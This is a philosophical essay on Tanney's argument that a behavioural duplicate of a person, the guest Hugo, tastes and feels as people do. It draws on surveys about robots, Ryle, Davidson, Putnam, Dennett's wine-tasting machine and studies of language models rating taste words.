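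Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested the worry with an experiment whose result would be a bigger problem for Tanney's view. They let people choose every statement that seemed right from a list that included "detected green", "saw green" and "identified the green box". Of 25 people, 7 (28 per cent) said that Jimmy saw green, against 16 of 28 (57 per cent) for Timmy. When they had other ways to describe what the robot did, most people apparently preferred not to say that it saw.

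Sytsma thought it odd that only half the participants said that Timmy detected green, since Timmy is a normal human being who has just found the green box. He suspected that the form of the list had affected the answers. Some statements mentioned a box and others only a colour, and people may have thought that they should not tick both "detected" and "saw". When he repeated the study with 90 people and a blue box, 42 per cent said that Jimmy saw blue. After he changed both statements to mention the box, slightly more than half said that Jimmy saw it. The figure rose again when he put "saw" first, and in a fourth study without "detected" the majority was clearly larger than chance would explain.

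These studies show that people do not say "saw" of Jimmy merely because they lack another word, since they could still tick "located" or "identified". They also show how easily a list of options can affect people's answers. In the first of the four, 67.5 per cent said that Timmy saw blue, so nearly a third of the participants did not tick a statement that almost nobody would dispute in ordinary conversation. An unticked box is therefore poor evidence that someone would withhold the word.

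The original pattern has otherwise held up well. Brian Talbot objected that quick reactions are poor evidence about consciousness, so Sytsma and Machery tested whether more careful thought changed the answers. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less likely to say that Jimmy saw blue. Most people also said this when the researchers printed the story so badly that participants had to read it slowly. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, reports that a large project to repeat forty studies in experimental philosophy included the original study, and that ordinary people were again more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

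Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the work across cultures and asked whether Jimmy was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". People accepted the first and resisted the second, as they had with "seeing" and "feeling". This result is less informative than it looks, because in everyday English an experience is usually a notable event, such as meeting a bear in the woods. Sytsma and Machery made this point in 2010 when they questioned the value of asking about a robot's "experience".

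Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, concluded that ordinary people do have a concept of felt experience, though not quite the same one philosophers have. But he had first told participants that "experiencers" have an inner life and that thermostats and bread machines do not. Sytsma objects that this measures how people use a distinction a researcher has just taught them.

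### Explaining what a household robot does

A rating of Jimmy records a verdict but not the reasons for it. Tanney's argument is also about how people explain conduct, and a study of household robots is more useful on that point. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the United Kingdom a picture of one of three robots: a plain machine with a gripper, a small humanoid, or a robot that looked very like a woman. Each participant read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each.

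Participants treated the robot as having mental capacities in most of their answers: 64 per cent for the plain machine, 72 per cent for the humanoid and 74 per cent for the robot that looked like a woman. One person wrote that it "saw creases in the fabric". A minority wrote instead about scanning or sensors, saying for instance that the dark had triggered the robot's sensors. This was most common for the plain machine. Kopecka and Such suspect that these participants accepted that the robot could respond to its surroundings but resisted the idea that it had a mind. They are much like the guest who says that Hugo "registered" the glare.

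The high percentages need careful interpretation. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as an explanation that refers to perception, reasoning that the robot must have perceived the fridge. They counted "To keep the plant healthy" as referring to a desire. Neither answer contains a consciousness word, and a person could give either one while thinking of the robot as an elaborate thermostat. Participants were also predicting what the robot would say about itself, which may differ from what they themselves would say about it.

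Still, people explained the same actions somewhat differently depending on how the robot looked. The effect was small, but it is a difficulty for a theory on which only the creature's abilities matter. Tanney could reply that it is a prejudice people would give up if someone pointed it out. Appearance also does not always have an effect. When Sytsma and Machery gave Jimmy a face with changing expressions, people still tended to say that he saw blue and felt no pain.

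Only four explanations mentioned a feeling, such as the robot being fed up with staying indoors. This fits the reluctance to say that Jimmy felt pain or anger, but household chores such as watering plants give a robot few occasions to show a feeling.

Surveys of public opinion about chatbots are even less relevant to Hugo. A chatbot may discuss wine very well, but it cannot taste a glass, compare it with another and take back what it said about the first. Someone who denies that it tastes anything is applying the ordinary standards correctly, while someone who thinks it has feelings may be responding only to its fluency. We can't infer from either opinion what that person would say about a dinner guest who did everything Paul does.

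### Zombies and duplicates

Fischer and Sytsma tested whether calling a creature like Hugo a "zombie" influences people's judgements about him. In a random sample from a large collection of American English, more than 80 per cent of uses of the word were in its film sense. Readers of a philosophical zombie story have to discard the film zombie's rotting flesh but keep its lack of conscious experience. According to Fischer and Sytsma, readers cannot fully do this, and partly imagine a shambling creature even though the story describes one that behaves exactly like a person.

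They found that people judged the same creatures differently when the story called them "duplicates" instead of "zombies", as this explanation predicts. Their study is about whether we can conceive of physical duplicates without experience, so it doesn't test how people would describe Hugo at the table. But it weakens one piece of evidence against Tanney, a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which about 60 per cent said that zombies are conceivable and 16 per cent said that they are not. Some of that majority may have been reacting to the word "zombie".

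Calling the creature a duplicate does not guarantee that people will answer in Tanney's favour. Reuter reviews the claim, among others, that people do not attribute phenomenally conscious states to duplicated hamsters. If that is so, people sometimes withhold experience from a copy that should behave just like the original. Hamsters are a limited test because they cannot describe or correct anything. It also matters that people know from the start that the hamster is a copy, whereas the guests had listened to Hugo for an evening before they learned what was in his head.

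### Can a survey show how people justify these words?

The evidence so far is mostly about how often people apply a word, but Step 1 is about how they defend applying it. People can often use a word in ways they wouldn't defend if challenged. In tournament chess, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it. A researcher who watched casual games might find that most players touch pieces and then change their minds, but this would not show that there was no such rule. She would learn more by watching what happens when an opponent objects. If the player apologises and moves the piece, both players accept the rule, however often they break it.

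A good test of Tanney's premise would look for the same kind of reaction. Participants would hear about Hugo's dinner and say whether he tasted the salt. The researcher would then tell them that he has no brain and ask whether they wanted to take back their answer, and why. She could do the same with Paul and the surgeon. If people kept the word for both men and gave what the men could do as their reason, that would be strong evidence for step 1. If they kept it for Paul but took it back for Hugo, even after some thought, that would be strong evidence against step 1.

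Some existing studies provide partial evidence. Sytsma and Machery asked participants to explain their answers about Jimmy, and Sytsma reports that few said they had used "see" only to mean that he processed information. Studies of careful readers also help, because a judgment that people still hold after reflection is more likely to express a standard they accept.

Wyrwa questions more generally whether these experiments measure what their designers say they measure. He argues that to find out whether people have a general concept of phenomenal consciousness, researchers would have to ask about every kind of state that philosophers call phenomenal, including thoughts and mental images, and also about states that are not phenomenal. None of the studies he reviews does this. But he accepts that they show how people attribute particular mental states, which is what matters for step 1.

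Tanney might answer a survey that went against her by saying that the participants had changed the concept without noticing, since she already says this of philosophers who believe in zombies. She can say this of some people in some moods. But if she said it of nearly everyone who refused to apply the word to Hugo, no survey could count against step 1, and she could no longer present that step as a reminder of what people ordinarily do. She would need a separate argument that their refusal was a mistake.

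Her opponent faces a similar limit. If most people accepted "he has no brain" as a reason for taking back "he tasted the salt", that reason would be part of the existing practice, and Tanney could not call it a revision. But that would not show that the practice is a good one, as the case of the witches showed. Whether Hugo's missing brain is a good reason depends on what "he tasted the salt" explains about a person, and whether it would explain the same thing about Hugo.

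## Do these words explain by naming an inner cause?

Ruth sent back a bottle of wine at a restaurant. When someone asks why, Paul says that it tasted of cork. Philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation this is. On a causal account, Paul is referring to a state inside Ruth, her tasting of the cork, and his explanation is true only if that state caused her to send the bottle back. On the rival account, which Tanney defends, Paul makes sense of what Ruth did by relating it to her abilities and circumstances. Ruth can tell spoiled wine from sound wine, and diners do not expect to pay for spoiled wine.

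Hugo would have sent back the same bottle. If Paul's remark explains an act by fitting it into a pattern, it also explains Hugo's act, which fits the same pattern. But if the remark explains by naming an inner cause, Hugo's act may have a different cause, and the doubter may be right that Hugo only "registered" the cork.

### Ryle on hidden causes

Tanney's account owes a great deal to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked what he called the official doctrine, on which mental words name episodes in a private stream of consciousness that only its owner can observe. If the doctrine were true, he argued, no teacher, biographer or friend could be sure that a comment about another person's mind was correct. Yet people make such comments constantly, usually get them right, and know how to correct them. They could do this before any philosopher suggested hidden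 causes, so their standards for using mental words can't come from that theory.

Ryle was arguing against an immaterial mind. Tanney's introduction to the 2009 edition extends his objection to physical causes, since other diners can't inspect Ruth's neurons any more than her soul. If Paul's remark were about her neurons, it would be at best a good guess, and Tanney thinks this would undermine the place of such remarks in everyday explanation. This extension is less convincing than Ryle's objection. A driver who hears grinding and says that her brake pads are worn is guessing about something she can't see, but her guess may still explain the noise well. Paul's remark could likewise be a guess about Ruth's neurons and still be a good explanation.

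Ryle's own account is that many mental words attribute dispositions. Some dispositions show themselves in only one way, but others, such as hardness, do so in indefinitely many. A hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who walks into it, for example. Human dispositions are more varied still, so no list of reactions could replace a word like "proud". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that he compared a statement attributing a disposition to an "inference ticket". For example, we can infer from "John knows French" that he will understand a French newspaper and manage a telephone call in French. We don't withdraw the statement if he makes no sense when drunk or in a panic.

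Many people feel that something must be going on inside John to make the statement true. Ryle replied that we know sugar is soluble without discovering a hidden process in it. He argued that if the inference from "soluble" to "it will dissolve in this tea" depended on a hidden process, the inference to that process would depend on another, and so on without end. He also thought that finding the process would only entitle us to make predictions we already make.

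The regress shows that people can be justified in making a prediction without knowing the mechanism behind it. But Ryle underestimated what else we can learn from the mechanism. A chemist who understands why sugar dissolves in water can work out which other liquids will dissolve it, which nobody could learn just by watching sugar dissolve in tea.

A dispositional account also fits "Ruth is fussy about wine" better than "it tasted of cork". Ryle held that when we give someone's motive, we bring a single act under a law-like generalisation about that person and do not infer an event that nobody witnessed. This is a plausible account of "She did it out of vanity", which resembles "The window broke because it was brittle". But the window also broke because a stone hit it, and tasting the cork seems more like the stone's impact than the brittleness, because it happened at a particular time and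 place. Ryle needs a different account of tasting if he is to avoid treating it as an inner event that caused the act.

### Tasting and having sensations

Ryle was unhappy with his book's chapter on sensation and observation because he had accepted there the official view that perceiving involves having sensations. He corrected this in a 1956 paper. People talk of feeling a pain, a tickle or nausea, but also of feeling that a surface is rough or that a car is starting to skid. Feeling a skid is a way of finding something out. Racing drivers are better at it than most people, and a careless driver can get it wrong, whereas nobody becomes more skilled at feeling nausea or makes a careless mistake about being in pain.

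Ryle argued that perceiving requires neither feeling something's temperature or texture nor having a feeling like a pain or a tickle. The tongue can feel that soup is hot or gritty, for example, but a person can taste the salt without either kind of feeling. Philosophers who say that all perceiving involves sensations must therefore mean something else by "sensations", often the "sense-impressions" that some theories of knowledge treat as the raw material of perception.

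Ryle objected that people would have to be conscious of these impressions, as they are of pains, and yet have no way of reporting them. People do not report them by using phrases like "it appears that", because someone can say that 15 × 16 appears to make 220 without having any special experience. People also do not need impressions as premises. A good speller sees a misprint at once, without first noticing black marks and then working out that they are wrong.

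On this view, we learn from "it tasted of cork" that Ruth detected a fault in the wine by tasting it rather than by reading about it on the label. The phrase does not refer to a sensation that then made her call the waiter. This helps Tanney, because as far as anyone at the table can tell, Hugo detects the same fault in the same way. An opponent will answer that Ruth can report an impression, for instance by saying that the wine tastes like damp cardboard. Ryle could say that her remark describes the wine, but it is hard to deny that we also learn something from it about what drinking the wine was like for her.

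Ryle's account works less well for pain. By his own distinction, having a pain is not a way of finding something out, so "he cried out because it hurt" can't mean that he successfully detected something. His view is therefore most convincing for words like "sees" and least convincing for "feels pain". Survey participants were willing to say that Jimmy, a simple robot, sees things, but not that it feels pain.

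### Davidson on acting for one reason among several

The causal account owes its present popularity mainly to Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). *Reasons, actions, and the will* reports that many philosophers before then firmly believed that reasons for action could not be causes of anything. Davidson argues, as Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, that a person's reason for an act consists of a "pro-attitude", such as a desire, and a belief that the act will satisfy it. For example, Ruth wants a drinkable wine and believes that she will get one by sending this bottle back. Her desire and belief make the act reasonable. But a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

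Suppose Ruth had also noticed that the bottle cost twice as much as she expected. She would then have had two reasons for sending it back, and either would make sense of what she did. If she acted because of the price, Paul's remark is false, even though the wine did taste of cork and she knew it. Davidson thought that only causation could distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had. The view that a reason explains an act by placing it in a pattern doesn't distinguish them, because both reasons do that. Speaks says Davidson's main support for the causal view is that there is no real alternative.

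Some earlier philosophers had objected that giving a reason only redescribes the act, whereas a cause must be distinct from its effect. Davidson replied that we can describe one event by mentioning another. "The event that the dentist's drilling caused" describes a patient's pain, but the pain and the drilling are still two events.

Tanney (1995), in *Why Reasons May Not be Causes*, argues that Davidson wants too determinate a relation between a reason and an act. As Robb explains her reply, the usual examples seem to need causation because philosophers leave out too much detail. With more detail, we can often see that one reason had more weight, or that the person openly gave it as her reason. Suppose Ruth asked the waiter for another bottle of the same wine at the same price, and had paid as much the month before without complaint. We can then tell, without examining anything inside her,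 that she objected to the cork.

A causal theorist can accept these details as evidence of what caused Ruth to act. Asking for the same wine suggests that she would have kept a sound bottle, and we identify causes partly by working out what would have happened otherwise. Tanney has to say that the details also help make it true that the cork was Ruth's reason. This is believable when there are many details. But if Ruth had left at once and never mentioned the wine again, Tanney might have to accept that there was no fact about which reason she acted on. Many people would find that hard to believe, especially if Ruth herself felt sure.

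Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, describes Davidson's challenge as a demand that non-causal accounts connect a person's reasons with both what she does and what she ought to do. Tanney's reply meets this demand in ordinary cases, but less clearly in others.

The causal account has a difficulty of its own, which Davidson later illustrated with a climber. The climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, though he never chose to let go. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not act for that reason. To be his reason for acting, they would have had to cause it "in the right way", and Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. One promising suggestion is that the desire and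 belief must continue to guide the movement. But we usually recognise guidance by how well a movement suits changing circumstances, which is close to what Tanney wants us to look at.

Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't show that Hugo failed to taste the cork. It requires only that some state of Ruth's caused her to send the bottle back. Something inside Hugo also caused him to send his back, and it responded to the cork, not the price, since he too would have ordered the same wine again. To deny that Hugo tasted the cork, a philosopher must add that "tasted" names a particular kind of cause, which people have and Hugo lacks.

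### Polio and pain

Putnam's example of polio shows how a word might name a particular kind of cause before anyone knows what the cause is. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) thinks "polio" already meant something like "the disease normally responsible for these symptoms" before doctors knew about the virus, and they left it to research to find out what that disease was. The alternative is that the word meant only that the symptoms were present, until doctors changed its meaning by requiring the virus for a diagnosis. In that case, doctors who had said that a virus caused polio were wrong at the time, because some patients had the symptoms without the virus, and a doctor who suspected that a patient with all the textbook symptoms did not have polio was contradicting himself. Putnam thinks it is much more sensible to say that these doctors were right.

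He suggests explaining "pain" in a similar way, as the feeling that people normally express by wincing or saying "ouch". Pains normally cause such responses, and a cause is not made up of its effects. Logical behaviourism is therefore mistaken, even though we explain the word "pain" by mentioning behaviour.

Suppose researchers discover that a certain nerve activity makes people wince, and that Hugo has nothing like it. If "pain" works like "polio", they could conclude, without changing the concept, that he has all the symptoms of pain but no pain. This would be a serious problem for Tanney's fourth step, the claim that every further reason for withholding the word adds a condition the concept did not contain.

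But Putnam's account of the word allows more than one cause. He says doctors could have found two, three or four origins of polio. If Hugo's inner workings make him wince as reliably as nerves make Paul wince, researchers might decide they had found a second origin of pain, though the analogy alone doesn't determine whether they should.

Putnam was not trying to restrict minds to creatures with nerves. In a note, he sketches the view that some mental words describe a creature's functional organisation, which many different materials could provide. Knowing that a creature prefers one thing to another, he says, doesn't tell us whether its chemistry is based on carbon or silicon. On this view, a functional duplicate of Ruth could prefer sound wine to corked wine whatever it was made of. It would still be an open question whether Hugo has that preference, because he might produce the same behaviour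 with a very different organisation, such as a stored list of responses.

Putnam also points out that a man can have severe polio without knowing it, but not severe pain. Any situation he can't tell apart from being in pain counts as being in pain. By contrast, if he hallucinates a pink elephant and can't tell it from a real one, that doesn't mean there is an elephant in the room.

This makes the nerve activity harder to compare to the virus. Suppose the researchers examine Paul, who has just burnt his tongue, and find that he lacks the activity too. A patient without the polio virus would accept that he had some other illness, but Paul would tell the researchers that they must have picked the wrong activity, because his tongue hurts. Tanney can use this case against anyone who thinks a scientist could overrule ordinary talk of pain by finding that a cause is missing. But the case also helps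 an opponent who thinks pain is the feeling itself, since Paul relies on how his tongue feels and not on how he behaves.

### People who hide their pain

Putnam's "super-spartans" have trained themselves to suppress every wince, scream and clenched fist because they think it wrong to show pain. They will admit to being in pain, but only in pleasant, even voices. Putnam then imagines that, after millions of years, their children are born sharing this outlook, so that not even the young show pain. In the final version, nobody in the community will even admit to being in pain. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, while giving no outward sign of it. Putnam concludes that "he is in pain" implies nothing about how a person behaves, or even would normally behave.

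A defence of behaviourism, *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, replies that most behaviourists claimed only that a difference in state of mind makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. Putnam's story gives them some support, because an adult super-spartan who comes to share our outlook starts to wince. If the behaviourists' principle were true without exception, creatures with exactly the same dispositions could not differ in their states of mind, so Hugo would feel whatever Paul feels. But someone who doubts that Hugo feels anything is already denying the principle.

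The super-spartans, who have pain without the behaviour, are not a counterexample to Tanney's view, because she doesn't claim that everyone in pain must show it. Hugo is supposed to be the opposite case. Putnam's suggestion for how we could discover that the silent spartans were in pain bears more directly on him. Putnam imagines researchers finding waves from human brains and learning to decode them into unspoken thoughts. When they use the same method on the spartans, they get coherent English, and it would be unreasonable to put this down to chance.

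Putnam then imagines a second kind of wave, found only in the spartans, which decodes into a private joke about fooling the researchers. In this case, the spartans have no pains and are only pretending to hide them. If the researchers found this second wave, they would have good reason to doubt that the first waves revealed the spartans' thoughts. Putnam therefore thinks that evidence from inside a creature can count for or against its being in pain.

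Suppose the guests could decode Hugo's thoughts and found him thinking, "I can't taste a thing, but I had better complain about the salt." Suppose too that he detects the salt in some other way and that his behaviour would never reveal the pretence. The guests would then have good reason to take back "he tasted the salt", even though he behaves exactly as Paul does. This is an exception to the claim that nothing inside a behavioural duplicate could justify withholding a word from it.

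Tanney can allow the exception because she accepts that people have silent thoughts, and because pretence is an ordinary reason for retracting a remark about what someone tasted. If the guests found the same thought in Paul, they would retract their remark about him too. She should therefore conclude that a ground counts against Hugo only if it would also count against Paul. Hugo's lack of a brain does not show that he is pretending, so an opponent needs another reason to think it matters.

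Putnam's own principle allows for such a reason. He calls it a tautology that a creature in the same state as a human in pain "in all relevant respects" is also in pain. If a creature matches a person in all the respects we know to be relevant, and we have no reason to suspect others, he tells us not to invent any. The guests still have to decide whether what Hugo is made of is relevant.

### Tanney's answer to the analogy

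If mental words do not explain in the way the names of diseases do, Tanney needs to say how they do explain. Her introduction to Ryle's book gives the example of a Martian anthropologist who watches two kicks in football. The ball goes into the net in the same way both times, but only one kick leads to cheering and a parade through the city. The Martian takes the ball, the net and the player back to his laboratory to find the difference. He can't find it there, because the difference is that only one kick scored a winning goal, and he would have to learn the game to understand that. Tanney thinks people make a similar mistake when they look inside the skull for a complete explanation of intelligence or seeing.

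The story shows that context can explain something that no inspection of the objects would reveal. But tasting cork is less like scoring a goal than Tanney's argument requires. Scoring a goal depends on there being rules, whereas a castaway could taste cork in a bottle that washed up on the beach even if nobody had ever had customs about wine. Numbing Ruth's tongue would stop her tasting it, even if the restaurant and its customs stayed the same. Tanney doesn't deny that people need working tongues to taste, but her example does not show that what happens inside a person is irrelevant to what tasting is.

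A better answer is that people want different things from the two kinds of explanation. Doctors wanted to prevent and treat polio, so they had good reason to group patients by what made them ill. Someone who asks why Ruth sent back the wine wants to know what she objected to. "It tasted of cork" answers that question, while a description of her nerves would not make her decision any more reasonable. Mosdell describes Tanney's related argument about Davidson's theory of weakness of will, the failure to do what one judges best. If a desire to follow one's better judgement moves a person simply because it is strong, its strength explains why she acted but not why the act was rational.

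This is a good reason to distinguish making sense of an act from finding what produced it, but it doesn't settle what the words refer to. We can explain a car crash by saying there was ice on the road without caring about the chemistry of ice. But a road covered in clear plastic would still have no ice on it, however badly the cars skidded. Likewise, "tasted" might refer to a particular kind of inner state even though people hardly ever care what kind it is.

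### What moves the arm

Robb makes a more modest point in favour of causes. Even if Tanney is right that we give reasons to make sense of people's conduct, something must still set Ruth's arm moving when she signals to the waiter and guide it past the glasses. Norms of good sense can't supply the energy for that movement. Robb thinks her movements call for a causal explanation because they respond so precisely to her surroundings, and that scientists may find that the best explanation involves internal representations, which are states inside her that stand for things such as the position of a glass.

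Tanney can concede all of this. If scientists find such representations, they will have explained how Ruth's arm moves, but not necessarily what "tasted" means. Hugo's arm movements also have causes, perhaps motors and a stored program, and Robb's point gives no reason to think that only Ruth's causes are compatible with tasting. Tanney must give up any suggestion that an account of people's reasons fully explains their behaviour, but her argument about Hugo doesn't depend on it.

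The two kinds of explanation are not entirely independent, though. If a recording showed that Ruth had pushed the bottle away before any wine reached her lips or nose, Paul would have to withdraw his remark. "Because it tasted of cork" is true only if the cork in the wine made a difference to what she did. This causal requirement concerns the wine and her response, and leaves open what happens between them. Hugo meets the requirement too, so it would give nobody a reason to refuse to say the same of him.

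### What survives if the causal account is right

Tanney's first three steps do not depend on a theory of explanation, so a follower of Davidson could accept them. But the fourth step requires that "tastes" and "feels pain" do not work like "polio", at least if Hugo lacks the relevant cause. The fifth step is that the changed concept no longer explains what the old one did. This step is weaker if the words name an inner cause, since only Hugo's conduct would then need a new explanation.

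How much of the argument holds therefore depends on which causal account is right. If "tasted" requires only some inner state that responds to flavours and guides what a creature does, Hugo tastes his soup and Tanney's conclusion stands. If it names a state with a particular role among other inner states, functional duplicates can taste, but we can't tell whether Hugo does without knowing how he is organised. If it names a type of nerve activity, neither Hugo nor a silicon functional duplicate tastes anything. Anyone who holds this last view would need to explain why the nerve activity is essential to tasting and not just how humans happen to do it. Davidson's argument about several reasons doesn't explain this, and Putnam's comparison with polio allows for the view without showing that it is correct.

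The role-based account is the most natural one for a causal theorist who doesn't want to tie tasting to human nerves. But we learn very little about the role of tasting from seeing someone send back a bottle, because a machine with a cork detector could do that too. We learn more when a person describes the fault, compares the bottle with another and changes her mind about it.

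## What does skill at describing tastes show about tasting?

People describe tastes less exactly than they describe colours. Anyone can check Ruth's claim that a label is green by comparing it with leaves. But when she calls a wine velvety, the people drinking with her may agree without being able to say what they have agreed about. Drinkers take many of their words from cloth, fruit or human character, and learn from one another when to use them. They can also borrow whole descriptions. Paul, whose heavy cold has dulled his sense of taste, could repeat "blackcurrant and pencil shavings" from the back of a bottle, and experienced drinkers might nod.

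An apt description is therefore weaker evidence of tasting than a correct colour report is of seeing. Someone who doubts that Hugo tastes anything could argue that his remarks about the soup and the wine, though apt, are easy to make without tasting. This argument is only as strong as its assumption that Hugo can do little besides make such remarks.

### Apt talk, samples and the whole pattern

People who talk aptly about food can say that lemons are sour, that pears go well with blue cheese and that an old claret may smell of cedar. Anyone could learn all of this from books.

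Describing samples takes more than reading about tastes. The describer has to say what an unlabelled spoonful is like and give much the same answer when the same sample is served again. This requires some way of detecting what is on the spoon.

An ordinary taster does much more than describe tastes. He prefers one wine and pours himself more of it. He pulls a face when he expects tea and gets coffee. After the eighth sample he can hardly tell one from another, and when he has a cold he misses distinctions that he drew easily the week before. He calls a wine sour, sips again and changes his mind. What he has just eaten or drunk also affects what he tastes. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, mentions that his breakfast orange juice tastes much less sweet after a bite of pancake with maple syrup, and that a swallow or two of coffee brings the sweetness back. The juice has not changed, so a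 device that only analysed the juice would describe it the same way each time.

Tanney's argument depends on this whole pattern, because Hugo must match Paul in ordinary situations, and these include colds, syrup and the wrong cup. A well-read person with no sense of taste or smell would be a counterexample to the claim that talking aptly about tastes is enough for tasting, and a laboratory instrument might be one to the claim that describing samples is enough.

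But she has no reason to say that only a creature with the whole pattern can taste. A baby who screws up his face at a slice of lemon has tasted it, though he can't describe anything. Many adults are also poor at describing tastes, and people who do badly in tests of this skill still taste their wine. Dennett allows that a machine might outdo professional wine tasters, but he bases this less on a high regard for the technology than on a proper scepticism about human powers, citing a 1983 study by Adrienne Lehrer.

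To duplicate Paul, Hugo must also share his failings, such as mixing up the same wines, because a machine that never made a mistake would be easy to tell apart from Paul. The chemical phenol-thio-urea tastes very bitter to about three-quarters of people and like water to everyone else. If it tastes like water to Paul, Hugo has to drink it without comment.

### Language models and the vocabulary of taste

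Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. They are a real example of something that can describe tastes well without having a mouth, and psychologists have used them to study how much a learner could pick up about the senses from words.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked several of OpenAI's GPT models to rate how similar pairs of named flavours were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten flavours included salt, quinine, artificial sweetener and a mixture of acid and sugar. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers then compared the answers with data from an older experiment on how often people confused one flavour with another. The best correlation for taste was 0.54, from GPT-3.5, where 1 would be a perfect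 match and 0 no relation. GPT-4 reached 0.92 for musical pitch and 0.89 for colours.

Part of the shortfall for taste may come from the human data. For spoken consonants, Marjieh and colleagues checked how well one half of their participants predicted the other half. The figure was only 0.46, and GPT-4 did slightly better. The researchers had no such check for taste. It is also unclear how much experience of tasting the task requires, since a chemist who had never eaten salt could guess that people would confuse it with a salt substitute.

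A later study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used far more words, about 4,400 in English. People had already rated how strongly they experience the thing each word names by tasting, smelling, seeing and so on, and four models rated the same words. For each quality, the researchers measured how closely pairs of people agreed and how closely each model agreed with each person. The table gives the difference in standard deviations for three of the senses and for how good or bad the thing is. At zero, a model agrees with a person about as well as another person does. A large positive number means it agrees much less well, and a negative number means it agrees better.

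| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Good or bad | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |

For GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini, the gap was wider for taste than for any of the other seventeen qualities in the study. GPT-4 had almost no gap. It was trained on pictures as well as text, but the pictures probably don't explain its success with taste, because people's ratings for taste and sight are almost uncorrelated (0.01). Richer text is a more likely explanation, and Marjieh and colleagues had suggested it for GPT-4's better performance across the senses. However, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared ratings across the senses together and found that ratings from the larger GPT models, including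 GPT-4, were close to human ratings but further from them than people's ratings were from one another.

The models rated tastes without tasting anything. When Xu and colleagues first asked to what extent "you" experience a thing by tasting it, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked to what extent human beings do. GPT-4's rating for honey is therefore an estimate about people, whereas a person who rates honey can remember eating it. The GPT ratings date from May and June 2023, and newer models may well have closed the gaps between model and human ratings. That would show that people have written enough about food for a model to predict their ratings from text, not that the models had come any closer to tasting honey.

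Language models are not behavioural duplicates, so their inability to taste is no objection to Tanney. Their skill with words does confirm that describing tastes well is a poor ground for saying that someone tastes. We already allow for this in everyday life, since nobody who knows that Paul has a cold will take his saying "blackcurrant" as a sign that he can taste the wine. But Hugo can tell the bottles apart with the labels off, so the doubter can't infer from GPT-4's success with words that Hugo is only talking.

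### The wine-tasting machine

A language model connected to chemical sensors would come close to a machine that Dennett imagined in 1988 as a replacement for a winery's human tasters. The machine's sensors do the work of taste buds and the nose, and a program classifies and describes what they detect. When someone pours in a sample, the machine prints a chemical analysis with a comment such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". It might beat the human tasters on every reasonable test of accuracy and consistency.

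Most readers will feel that the machine still doesn't have, or enjoy, what people have when they taste a wine. Dennett says that anyone who feels this believes in "qualia", the philosophers' term for the ways things seem to us. He uses the example to draw out this belief so that he can attack it, and he warns that the example is misleading. He accepts that people have conscious experiences and that these have properties, but he denies that the properties are special in the way that defenders of qualia suppose.

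According to these defenders, the machine lacks the flavour as it is for the taster, which is something beyond the information in the sample and everything the taster goes on to do or believe. As Dennett describes the traditional view, nobody can put this flavour fully into words or compare it with anyone else's. It belongs to the experience itself, regardless of how the experience relates to anything else, and the taster knows it directly. Tests of behaviour, and even of physiology, would not detect it.

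But readers may have a more ordinary reason for their reluctance. The machine only describes samples. It never asks for another glass, and it has no mouth in which the taste of syrup could linger and change its report. They might deny that it tastes wine just as they would deny that a salt meter tastes soup.

To find out which reason a reader is relying on, we could add the rest of the pattern bit by bit. Engineers might give the machine a mouth, then favourite wines, then an appetite that fails when it has a cold, until it behaved like Hugo. If the reader grew less sure that it tasted nothing, she had been judging largely by what the machine could do. If she remained just as sure, she must think that a flavour is something separate from all of a taster's reactions, a view that Dennett addresses with further examples.

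Two of his characters, Chase and Sanborn, taste coffee for Maxwell House. Both loved the coffee when they joined but no longer like it. Chase says that it tastes the same as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards are the same, but that the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the machinery behind them. Blind tastings would help to check their stories. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he drank a few minutes ago, we have little reason to trust his claim about how it tasted six years ago. But a change in flavour and a change in attitude can have the same effect on what a taster says and does, so when the changes are small, no test can tell them apart, and neither can Chase from memory.

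In a more extreme version, a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase gradually adapts until he calls sugar sweet again and his food preferences return to normal. The old flavours may have come back, or they may still be scrambled and his memories of how things used to taste may have shifted to match. Dennett argues that Chase couldn't tell which had happened, and that a full account of his nervous system wouldn't settle it either.

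These stories are a serious problem for anyone who thinks people can't be wrong about whether things taste to them as they did years ago. They are less of a problem for someone who claims only to know how her coffee tastes to her now. Dennett anticipates this claim and asks what its point is if it implies nothing about what happened to Chase or Sanborn. She can answer that she meant that there is some way the coffee tastes to her and none for the machine, and that she wasn't trying to explain Chase's or Sanborn's history.

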